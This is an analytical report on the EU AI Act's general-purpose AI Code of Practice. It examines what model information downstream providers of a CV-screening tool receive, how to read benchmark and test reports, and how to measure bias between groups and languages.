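The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) would have given downstream providers more information about the model than the final form of July 2025 does. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed in December 2024. The table compares the information that the two drafts and the final form assign to downstream providers.

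| Information | First draft | Second draft | Final form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Total and active | Total and active | Range for the total |
| Evidence of authenticity | Yes | Yes | Authorities only |
| High-risk uses for which the model is suitable | Yes | Yes | No specific item |
| Description of the data | Main characteristics | General description | Type, provenance and curation |
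| Share of data from each source | Yes | Authorities only | No item |
| Period of data collection | No specific item | Yes | No item |
| Test results | Authorities only | Authorities only | No item |

Several of the dropped items would have helped the maker of a CV-screening tool. The first two drafts would have required the AI company to state which types of high-risk system, if any, its model was suitable for. The collection period would have indicated how recent the model's knowledge of job titles and qualifications was. The number of active parameters, those a model uses for each piece of output, strongly affects what the model costs to run. In some models, they are only a small part of the total. The final form does not record their number, even for the AI Office.

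Neither of these two drafts included test results among the downstream items, so providing them automatically under the Code would be a new requirement rather than the return of one that the drafters removed.

The third draft, published in March 2025, introduced the form and a general commitment to give downstream providers any additional information they needed "in a timely manner", whether or not they requested it. The final text added the 14-day limit but made the duty depend on a request and limited information on capabilities and limitations to what is relevant for integration. These changes help a company with a precise question but, at least on paper, leave one that does not know what to ask worse off. In practice, such a company would have had difficulty showing under the third draft that information nobody had requested was late.

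The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that gave feedback in three rounds, is concerned that the final round focused on model providers and may have weakened the standard. The drafts only partly support this. The requirement to tell downstream providers what share of the data came from each source was already gone by the second draft, and the 14-day limit, which benefits them, appeared only in the final text.

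It is hard to establish why particular items changed. The AI Office's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) counts 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. In its survey on the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office asked model providers which items would cost most to document and which they would prefer to keep private. It promised to keep the responses confidential, so the public record consists mainly of submissions that organisations chose to release.

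### How much to disclose, and to whom

ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, argued in its comments on the first draft that the Code should match the requirements for high-risk systems. Many of those requirements are technical, and companies will often have to meet them at the level of the model, which they do not control. If the Code does not help them, ALLAI expects companies either to avoid general-purpose models or to leave innovation to the few developers that know their own models. The final form gives downstream providers less information about the data than the draft ALLAI criticised, which strengthens its argument.

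Model providers can reply that testing a finished system is the job of that system's provider. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, takes this position on systemic-risk models. It accepts that model providers can offer tools and best practices for high-risk systems but opposes any obligation to evaluate those systems. This is a good reason to refuse a software company's request to test its CV-screening tool, but it doesn't justify withholding facts about the model that only the model provider knows. ALLAI's argument requires only that model providers share those facts.

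The same submission objects to parts of the form because they go beyond the Act or touch on trade secrets. It proposes giving the number of data points as a range and removing the items on synthetic data, on the computation needed to run a model, and on how a systemic-risk model's architecture departs from standard designs. The final form drops the architecture item and gives national authorities a less exact number of data points. The AI Office still gets the more exact number and the items on synthetic data and computation. None of this information goes to downstream providers, so the objections do little to justify withholding the languages or domains of the data from them.

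The *Code of Practice Position Paper* from the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation, raised the opposite concern about the third draft, criticising the form for leaving downstream providers without information on architecture, data management and energy use. The final form gives them a very short description of the architecture and one of data curation, but nothing on energy use.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours limited disclosure, also supports giving downstream companies more information than the form does. Its *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation FUTURE-PROOF AI ACT* argues that each audience should get the information it needs and no more. For companies that build on a model, it recommends model cards, short documents that typically cover training procedures, evaluation metrics, risks and limitations. It opposes disclosing as much to the general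 public because of trade secrets, competition and possible misuse, and because most people could not interpret the information. If one accepts the principle of matching information to need, the form is too narrow for downstream providers.

The Transparency chapter requires signatories to publish only their contact details and encourages them to consider publishing more. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) had already objected to this limited requirement in the third draft. ODI wants future rules to make public documentation compulsory so that researchers, civil society organisations and journalists can examine it. These readers are better able to interpret technical information than the general public that the Center for Data Innovation has in mind. The Center's worry about secrecy is also greatest for the training data, which the form does not require anyone to hand over.

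ODI also warns that the form's open text boxes allow answers too sparse to be useful, and proposes specific criteria and a machine-readable format. Because fixed criteria could burden small providers, ODI recommends separate guidance for them. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* is more favourable to the form. The organisation, a coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, welcomes a common template because documentation is most useful when readers can compare models. It also asks for guidance on what providers should publish. Shared headings make comparison easier, but providers can still give very different levels of detail under each one.

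Publication would also help deployers, who have no right to the form. It is unclear how much of the form the software company may pass on to the employer. The chapter's introductory note requires all recipients to keep the information confidential, while the notice on the form mentions only the AI Office and national authorities, though in the third draft it also included downstream providers. Until this is clearer, the software company should get the AI company's permission to share the relevant entries with its customers.

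The case for publication is strongest for the 20 items that downstream providers already receive. Any company that intends to build on a model, possibly including the model provider's competitors, can ask for them, so they can hardly be among the provider's most sensitive secrets. The secrecy argument is more serious for the items reserved for the authorities, and a confidential answer to a specific request would often give the software company what it needs.

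## Information needed to judge quality and performance

The software company has to know which facts about the model it needs before it can make a specific request to the AI company. What it must later show about its own tool determines most of the facts it needs about quality and performance.

### What the maker of a high-risk system must show

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks, and to remain so consistently throughout their lifecycle. It sets no minimum figure because the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. A robust system copes as well as possible with errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. For a CV-screening tool, these include crooked scans and dates written in an unusual order.

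Under Articles 13(3)(b) and 15(3), the system's provider must also give deployers instructions for use that state the system's levels of accuracy and robustness, the accuracy metrics, and the known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels. From December 2027, the instructions for a new screening tool might state that it finds all employment dates in 93% of CVs, but in a smaller share of scanned CVs.

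The software company has to measure these figures itself because they describe the whole tool, not just the model inside it. Its test covers only the model as it was that week, so the company needs to know when the model will change. It also needs to know about any failures the AI company is already aware of.

Article 15 tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but it does not prescribe how to measure accuracy. A benchmark combines a set of test questions with a metric for scoring the answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Commission's Joint Research Centre that does not represent the Commission's position, reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to play a significant role in complying with the article, but their findings are mostly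 reasons for caution. The recurring complaints are that developers document test data poorly, that test questions leak into training data, and that testers mistake noise for real differences. Many benchmarks also fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure, and companies have commercial reasons to game them. Because the review deliberately collected criticism, it shows which problems researchers have found but not how common they are.

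### What a usable test report contains

Suppose the AI company tells the software company that its model extracts employment dates from CVs "with 94% accuracy". The table lists nine more things the software company needs to know, with an invented answer for each.

| Information | Example of a usable answer |
|---|---|
| Task and dataset | Finding the start and end date of every job in 2,000 CVs, a quarter of them in two columns |
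| Metric | Share of CVs with every date right; a wrongly blank date counts as an error |
| Prompt and settings | Full text of the prompt, high reasoning effort, CVs supplied as images |
| Number of runs | Four per CV, with all four right for 90% of CVs |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval from 93% to 95% |
| Exact model version | The version released on 3 November 2026 |
| Test contamination | Staff wrote the CVs for this test and never published them |
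| Known failures | Most errors are dates taken from the wrong column |
| Notice of changes | 60 days' notice, with both versions available until then |

### Task, dataset and metric

A score is a guide only to material that resembles the test material. If the AI company tested single-column English CVs, its 94% tells the software company little about scans or two-column layouts. (A breakdown by language or group of applicants matters for equity as well.)

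The metric can matter just as much. If 94% is the share of individual dates that the model gets right, and its errors are independent, it would get every date right in only about 54% of CVs with ten dates. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult documents, so the true figure would probably be higher, but the software company can't work it out from the 94% alone.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, shows how differently two metrics can rank the same models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has one short answer, such as a name or a date. The model being tested has no search tools and is told to answer only if it is confident.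 Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Every question in the test has an answer. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model did not answer correctly for which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning effort. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

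That gap is not decisive, because the hallucination rate does not measure how many questions a model gets right. A model that declined every question would be useless but have a rate of zero. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so Fable 5.2 must answer about 12% of all questions incorrectly. That is more than half of the 21% it does not get right, so its hallucination rate is close to Astra's.

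The best metric for the software company depends on the consequences of an error. If its tool sends CVs with missing dates to a recruiter, a blank takes a minute to check, while an invented date can change an applicant's rank without anyone noticing. The company would then accept somewhat lower accuracy in return for fewer invented answers.

### Prompts, settings and repeated runs

The same model can get different scores if the tester changes the prompt or the settings. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which the phrasing of benchmark questions substantially changed the results. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) notes that multiple-choice scores can also differ depending on whether the tester lets the model write its answer or compares the probabilities that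 the model assigns to the options. The developer of a CV-screening tool that uses the model's written output therefore needs a score from written output.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on settings and repeated runs. The benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture, sorting a list or reading a sign. They form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the task. The Google researchers who built it kept a question only if at least one of several models had answered it incorrectly during preparation and at least three of four people had solved the original without tools. They then gave every question six times to each of 18 models and used another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to grade the answers.

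On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. A stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, so that all 16 answers are correct. On this score, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries, its single-try score for that question is 83%. Only five of the 15 ways to pick four of those tries leave out the wrong one, so the chance that all four are correct is one third. A family's score is the product of the results for its four questions.

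Scores inevitably drop when a test demands 16 correct answers, but they drop less if a model's errors are concentrated on particular questions. A model that was right 97% of the time and failed at random would get all 16 right in only about 61% of cases. The leading models do much better because their errors are concentrated in this way. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try and 97.5% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times, so its result on a given question rarely changed between tries. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model failed on all six tries.

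When one of the top 12 models made any error in a family of four questions, it usually made errors on only one of them. The software company will therefore miss many errors if it only runs the same CV several times. It should also vary the CV, for instance by moving the dates to the other column or changing the employers' names.

These figures are more useful for comparing models and settings than for predicting an error rate in recruitment. They do not show that leading models fail one simple task in seven, because the test was built from questions that had caused trouble before, and individual people got only 90.8% of the original questions right. The researchers work for one of the companies tested, but this is a smaller worry because OpenAI's models took the top two places.

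Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before answering, had a large effect. Reducing it from high to low cut Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 80.5% to 63.1%. The model's score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-based tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual tasks. GPT-6 Astra lost 2.5 points overall. The software company may well want to use low effort because it usually costs less. A score measured at high effort is then a poor guide to the performance it will get, and the size of the error depends on the model.

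One run is often enough to compare averages over a large set of questions. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested models on a project-management method and found that average scores differed by at most 1.6 percentage points over five runs. Jackson and colleagues run AA-Omniscience only once per model because ten repetitions barely changed the overall score of the models they checked. But individual answers can change even when the average stays the same, and an applicant is affected by the answer about their own CV. If the tool could rank the same person third in one run and thirtieth in the next, the software company needs results for repeated runs.

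### Uncertainty, contamination and known failures

A score from a small test can differ from the model's true accuracy by chance. With 200 CVs, a measured accuracy of 94% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 91% to 97%, so a competing model that scores 92% may be the better one. With 2,000 CVs, the interval shrinks to about 93% to 95%. Raza and colleagues propose reporting such an interval with every score. On Humanity's First Exam, for example, GPT-6.2 Sol's strict score is 86.9%, give or take 5.2 points, and Gemini 4 Neon's is 85.8%, give or take 5.8, so their ranking is no reason to choose one over the other. An interval reflects only the chance involved in sampling the test CVs, and does not account for errors that arise when those CVs are unlike real ones.

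Contamination means that the model's training data contained the test questions or their answers. The score then partly measures memory, and accuracy on new CVs may be lower. The software company usually cannot search the training data, so it depends on the AI company to check. Test developers can reduce the problem by keeping questions private. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that 60% of its general index now relies on private questions or withheld answers.

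Publishing some of a benchmark's questions does not always inflate the results. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between scores on public and private questions across 86 models. Raza and colleagues propose discarding a benchmark result once their measure of contamination reaches 0.40, but they have not yet validated their framework in practice. The software company's safest option is to test with unpublished CVs.

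A software company cannot tell from a score alone what kinds of errors a model makes. In Humanity's First Exam, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. When a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element 40% of the time. A language model assigned these labels, so the shares are approximate, though a second model agreed on the cause in 84% of cases. Near misses are particularly dangerous in recruitment, because a recruiter will notice if a job's start date is given as 1820, but not if it is given as 2020 instead of 2021. If the AI company knows of such errors and reports them, the software company can check the dates against the original text. The software company will also need this information to describe foreseeable circumstances in its instructions for use.

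### Model versions and regression testing

A test result applies to the version of the model that the tester used. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to select question variants in the summer of 2026. Before they ran the final evaluation, Google retired the model and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their results. A software company could likewise find its tool running on a different model without having changed its code.

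A new version of a model can improve overall but get worse at a particular task. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, on its general index but three points lower on its coding index. The new model was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers, which lowered its score on one component test by 14 points and caused the drop in the coding index. A company whose tool depends on complete answers could not detect this problem from an index score. Updates can also bring large gains. On the strict measure of Humanity's First Exam, Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2.

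Companies detect such changes with regression tests. The software company keeps a fixed set of CVs with the correct answers, runs the old and new versions on it with the same prompt and settings, and compares the results CV by CV. Suppose the old version gets 188 of 200 CVs right and the new one gets 190. The new version may have corrected all 12 of the old version's errors but made ten new ones. If all ten involve applicants with two jobs at once, the company has to change its prompt or stay with the old version for now.

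The software company can run this comparison only while it has access to both versions, so it needs notice before the switch. Since Article 53 does not expressly require this notice, the company should try to secure in its contract dated model versions, advance notice and a period when both versions are available.

Benchmarks also change. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. The software company should therefore ask for the benchmark's version as well as the model's.

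### Evaluation Cards

Public test reports often lack the details that a downstream company needs, as Reuel, Chim and colleagues found when they built a system for collecting them (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026). An Evaluation Card is an online record that combines information on a benchmark, the test run and the model. To decide what it should contain, the researchers reviewed 52 papers, extracted 730 recommendations, and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The resulting framework covers an evaluation's design, preparation, execution, later maintenance and publication. The cards include only items likely to appear in published material, and the system checks a benchmark's documentation against 28 fields to measure how complete it is.

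| Part of the card | Examples of the information | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Purpose, scoring rules, intended uses, known limitations | Auto-BenchmarkCards, which generates descriptions of benchmarks |
| Test run | Score, prompt template, temperature, maximum output length, who ran the test | Every Eval Ever, a shared repository of results |
| Model | Release date, number of parameters, access to the weights | Public catalogues of models |

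Software fills in nearly all of this information. Auto-BenchmarkCards uses a language model to write each description from catalogues, code repositories and papers, and then checks the facts. Every Eval Ever converts results from common testing software into one format. The only field developers fill in themselves records whether the model or benchmark is still maintained. The process is automated because developers have not widely adopted documentation that they must complete by hand. Signatories to the Code also complete its Model Documentation Form by hand, but they have a legal duty to document their models.

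Each score on a card has a path that shows exactly what it measures. For example, a card may list a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" and specify that this is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported by Artificial Analysis. The card also shows who reported each score and flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, and differences between reported scores. Specialists can see the missing fields by name, while other readers get a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

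The cards were applied to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, was missing in 93.9%. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had reported results. The developers' reports contained none of the basic settings, and the outside parties' reports contained 16.6% of them on average.

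Independent confirmation is also rare, since only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Where several parties had reported results, the differences exceeded a 5% threshold in 7.2% of the combinations. In a narrower set of 181 groups of results, where several organisations had reported on the same metric, the share was 51.9%. The threshold does not account for chance, so some of these differences may be random variation.

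The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation fields filled. This figure probably understates how much developers report, because the system had a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and developers may have stated settings in documents it never processed. But a software company comparing ten models could also miss those settings, because it cannot search every appendix. Complete reporting is feasible, since Artificial Analysis publishes its prompts, temperatures, output limits and number of runs.

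The cards have two weaknesses for a company that builds on a model. A complete card can describe a poor test, because the system checks whether information is present, not whether the method is sound. The software also has to reconcile names such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613", which is a dated version. A card that listed both as the same model could hide the kind of change a regression test is meant to detect. Even so, the fields for the test run make a good checklist for a request under Measure 1.2.

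### What general benchmarks can contribute

There is good evidence that even a perfectly documented benchmark can reveal little about a downstream company's own use of a model. Artificial Analysis warns that its general index may not apply directly to every use case, and the index consists mainly of English text. AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers, while a CV-screening tool gives the model the CV to read. Jackson and colleagues found that general capability did not reliably predict either knowledge or a low hallucination rate.

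Companies also can't reliably use common sense to predict where a model will fail. In Humanity's First Exam, the categories that were hardest for people tended to be the easiest for models. A model that solves difficult logic puzzles may therefore still misread a simple table.

Rankings also change too fast to settle which model to choose. Claude Opus 5.5 led when Artificial Analysis launched the current version of its index on 27 October 2026. A day later, Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), and by 17 November Claude Fable 5.2 led.

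But large differences on a relevant part of a benchmark still help a company draw up a shortlist. On the visual tasks in Humanity's First Exam, the strict scores of the 18 models ranged from 4.1% to 90.2%. A company whose tool reads scanned CVs can reasonably drop the weakest models without testing them, because a gap that large is unlikely to reverse on the company's own documents. A gap of one or two points is not enough to rule out a model without testing it.

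Benchmarks can also help the company decide what to test locally. The results of AA-Omniscience are a reason to include CVs with missing dates and see whether the model leaves the field blank. The company can copy the design of Humanity's First Exam by making several versions of each document and running each version several times. Fifty CVs in four versions, with four runs each, make 800 requests per model. The requests are easy to automate, but someone has to adapt the prompt to each model and read its errors, which is manageable for three models but hardly for 18.

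## Information needed to judge equity between groups and languages

A CV-screening tool that is accurate on average can still make most of its errors on applicants who belong to one group or write in one language. The Act requires the software company to look for such differences, but some of them are caused by the model, which the AI company trained.

### Duties to find bias and report it

Article 10(2)(f) requires the software company to examine its datasets for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Under point (g), it must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, also requires datasets to be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose and, where relevant, to reflect the place where people will use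 it, so a company that sells its tool in Poland can't rely on a test with German CVs.

It is less clear whether these duties extend to the AI company's training data. Article 10(6) limits them to test data if the developer of a system does not use "techniques involving the training of AI models". A software company that only writes prompts for a finished model can argue that it has trained nothing. An authority could reply that the tool depends on a trained model, so the training data count too. The software company could then hardly comply, because it never sees those data. In either case, it has to consider the model's biases, because Article 9 requires it to manage risks to fundamental rights. The checklist by Punzi and colleagues includes the question of whether the company has analysed the risks of integrating another company's model, including biases in the model's outputs.

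The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to include the tool's performance for specific groups of people and information about the datasets only "when appropriate". A reluctant provider could use this qualification to leave out both. But the instructions must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the tool may create risks to fundamental rights, without that qualification. If the software company knows that its tool often misreads Polish CVs, it should disclose that even if it considers a full table of results by group inappropriate.

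Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, these are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. This includes a city council that uses the screening tool, but not a car manufacturer. The council must identify the groups the tool is likely to affect and the specific harms they risk, taking into account the instructions for use. If the instructions contain no results by group, the council has to estimate those risks without them. It may rely on an assessment that the software company has already done, but this helps only if the company measured the differences between groups.

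### Permission to use sensitive data

A company can compare groups only if it knows which group each person belongs to. EU data-protection law generally prohibits processing special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and the language of a CV are not special categories, so a company can compare results by them under the ordinary data-protection rules.

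Article 10(5) used to let providers of high-risk systems process special-category data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment deleted that paragraph and moved the permission to a new Article 4a, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. A provider may use such data only as far as strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must pseudonymise the data, control and document access, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. According to recital 9 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the permission should apply before the high-risk rules do, so that providers can prepare.

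Article 4a also extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other systems and models. The AI company may now use special-category data to test its own model, and the employer may use such data to check how the tool treats its applicants, under the same conditions. The recital's reason is that bias can also result from what deployers do or arise in systems outside the high-risk category. The EU's data-protection authorities had listed this extension among their key concerns about the proposal, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment does not oblige anyone to look for bias. But an AI company can now hardly argue that data-protection law prevents it from testing for ethnic bias.

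Companies must not give other parties access to the sensitive data. The software company therefore cannot send the AI company a file of real applicants labelled by ethnic origin. Even sending real CVs that reveal such information to the AI company's API could be a problem if the AI company can read them. Testing with invented CVs is safer, as is keeping the group labels in-house and sending only text that does not reveal them. Article 4a doesn't prevent the two companies from exchanging results.

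### How an average hides a weak result

Suppose the tool extracts every date correctly from 90% of CVs. Its accuracy is 94% for the majority, who make up 80% of applicants, and 74% for the minority, who make up the other 20%. Among 1,000 applicants, 48 from the majority and 52 from the minority have an error in their record. The minority therefore has more than half of the errors, and an applicant from the minority is more than four times as likely to have one as an applicant from the majority.

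*Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (Kulkarni and Visweswaran, 2026) cites a study of 56 algorithms for detecting irregular heartbeats. Accuracy differed by 39% between Black and Asian subjects even though the overall figures were similar. These algorithms read electrocardiograms and are not language models, but a language model's average score can hide a weak result for one group in the same way. In the same study, retraining a model with an additional constraint greatly reduced the differences between groups, with a modest loss in performance. Developers can only make that trade-off if they have measured the groups separately.

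The software company also needs enough test cases from the minority. The table shows how the margin of error around the 74% depends on how many there are.

| Minority CVs in the test | 95% margin around 74% | Random test needed to include that many |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 points | 250 CVs |
| 300 | 5 points | 1,500 CVs |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 5,000 CVs |

With 50 cases, the minority's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 86%. The company would see a gap but not know whether it was moderate or severe, and it could easily miss a smaller one. If the true figures were 94% and 89%, a company testing 300 CVs from each group would miss the difference about four times in ten. With 1,000 from each group, the margin of error for the difference is about 2.4 points, and the company would almost always detect it.

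To test 1,000 CVs from the minority, the company can select 1,000 from each group instead of collecting 5,000 overall. It then has to weight the results by each group's share of applicants when it calculates overall accuracy. Without weighting, the average in this example would be 84% instead of 90%.

A provider should therefore report the number of test cases, the accuracy and the 95% interval for each group and language. It should also report the differences between them, with their own intervals. About 300 cases per group are enough to measure a 20-point gap to within about six points. Where a five-point gap would matter, as it does in hiring, 1,000 per group is a reasonable target. If a provider has fewer cases, it should still publish the result with its wide interval, unless the group is so small that the figure could identify someone. A provider that compares many groups should also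 check any surprising gap on new CVs, since about one comparison in 20 will show a difference by chance.

The tool can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them unequally. If its errors tend to overstate the work experience of majority applicants and understate that of minority applicants, they help the first group and harm the second. The provider should therefore also report whether errors tend to move each group's applicants up or down the ranking.

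### Where bias enters the model

Much of a language model's bias appears early in training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 versions of models saved at different points in training. It measured how often a model preferred the stereotype in pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether Italy is full of lazy or diligent people. A score of 50% means no preference. In one model with a billion parameters, the score rose most sharply within the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was acquiring basic language skills. Later training changed the overall score little.

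The effects of the training data were hard to predict. When developers left the web forum Reddit out of one dataset, the model's gender score moved closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but its race score moved in opposite directions on the two. A model trained on a mixture of two datasets scored 63.5% on one benchmark, higher than the models trained on either dataset alone (61.0% and 61.9%). Ten models that differed only in the random starting point of their training had overall scores within four points of each other, but their scores on stereotypes about physical appearance were up to 19 points apart. Some of that larger spread is probably chance, because far fewer sentences cover physical appearance than make up the whole benchmark.

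Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training, which only the AI company can do. Their evidence for this is incomplete because they studied small open models and tested the effect of ordinary later training, not of training designed to remove bias. Their results show, however, that a description of the training data is a poor substitute for measuring the finished model.

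Further training on human preferences can also introduce or preserve bias. In this training, developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score the first model's answers. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compared 24 reward models and found practically no correlation (−0.09) between their scores on a standard benchmark and the size of their gender bias. A reward model's high benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a provider's preference training was free of gender bias.

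Gaps in language coverage can cause errors whoever the applicant is. A model trained on little Polish text, for example, may mistake the name of a Polish vocational school for an employer. An applicant with a Polish name who writes in perfect English avoids that problem but may be stereotyped. The software company has to test for both. Hospitals have a similar reason to test languages separately, because Kulkarni and Visweswaran report significant inaccuracies in AI translation tools in clinical settings.

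The best test of language coverage uses the same CVs in two languages, so that differences in the applicants' careers cannot affect the result. Suppose the company has 300 English CVs translated into Polish, and the tool gets 24 of them right only in English and nine right only in Polish. Its accuracy is five percentage points higher in English, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A professional translator should check the Polish versions, because otherwise the test may measure translation quality.

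### Whether a model's bias affects decisions

Researchers disagree about how far a model's general bias carries over into its applications. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that earlier research found weak links in some studies of fine-tuned models and stronger ones where developers only prompted the model. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the most relevant recent experiments compare different things.

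*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models on 1,032 prompts each, using Chilean surnames, which can signal social class. In some prompts, the model had to divide 100 points between possible answers, for instance about how prestigious a university someone with a given surname had attended. In others, it had to assess candidates for jobs, university places, research fellowships or legal aid. Their profiles were identical except for the name.

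Seven of the eight models associated elite surnames with high status significantly more than common surnames. The difference was largest for Gemini 3.6 Flash, at 62 points. Yet that model and four others gave almost equal scores to candidates who differed only in surname. The differences were within a tenth of a standard deviation, the margin Abdullah X had set in advance for a practically negligible effect. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20.

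Eight models are too few to rule out a link, since the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The result for Gemini 3.6 Flash is more informative because it shows that a model can have a strong association that hardly affects how it assesses candidates. But the profiles gave clear evidence about every candidate, so a surname could affect the assessment less than it could with a thin or ambiguous CV.

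*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Apple, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave four open models 3,160 sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two people with different occupations. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They measured this using both the probabilities the model assigned to possible continuations and its answers to multiple-choice prompts. The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. In a separate question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

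These correlations mean that if a model treats an occupation as male before prompting, it usually still does so afterwards. They do not show that a model with a low bias score will treat job applicants fairly, because both measurements used the same kind of sentences. The change in the size of the bias also varied between models. Prompting without examples reduced the average bias of Llama 3 70B from 22% to 10%, but left that of Falcon 40B almost unchanged at 28%. Falcon's bias was 45% where the pronoun could refer to either person and 11% where the sentence made clear who was meant. The software company should therefore include incomplete and ambiguous CVs in its tests.

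Results from one application may not carry over to another either. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared seven models on three standard tests of gender bias and three writing tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of typical users, and exercises for people learning English. For the writing tasks, choosing the model that was least biased on the standard tests was no better than choosing one at random. Bias in one writing task was also a poor predictor of bias in the others. The models are now old, but no later result cited here shows that a general score can replace testing a model in its actual use.

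For a hiring tool, such a test can use matched CVs. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) added subtle sociocultural markers to anonymised CVs and had 18 models compare each one with a neutral version with the same qualifications. Each comparison ran in both orders, because a model may favour whichever CV comes first. If the software company's tool scores applicants one at a time, its test should too. The test should also include CVs without a name. In Abdullah X's experiment, Qwen 3.7 Max scored candidates 2.7 points lower with an elite surname, and 3.3 points lower with a common one, than the same candidates without a name. Comparing only the two surname groups would have missed most of that effect.

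### What the model provider should disclose

Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that nobody can define fair outcomes for a general-purpose model in advance, because fairness depends on the use. They propose instead to specify what each party should find out and disclose. In their view, model providers should study how their development decisions affect bias or, if they lack the resources, disclose enough for outside researchers to do it. Providers should also disclose which companies use their models, because if many employers' tools rely on the same model, an applicant can face the same error at several employers.

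Companies that build on a model should test it in context, before and after release. Raman and colleagues also want them to disclose what they use it for, which social groups their users belong to, and how the system adapts to individual users. Some of this information could go only to auditors and authorities.

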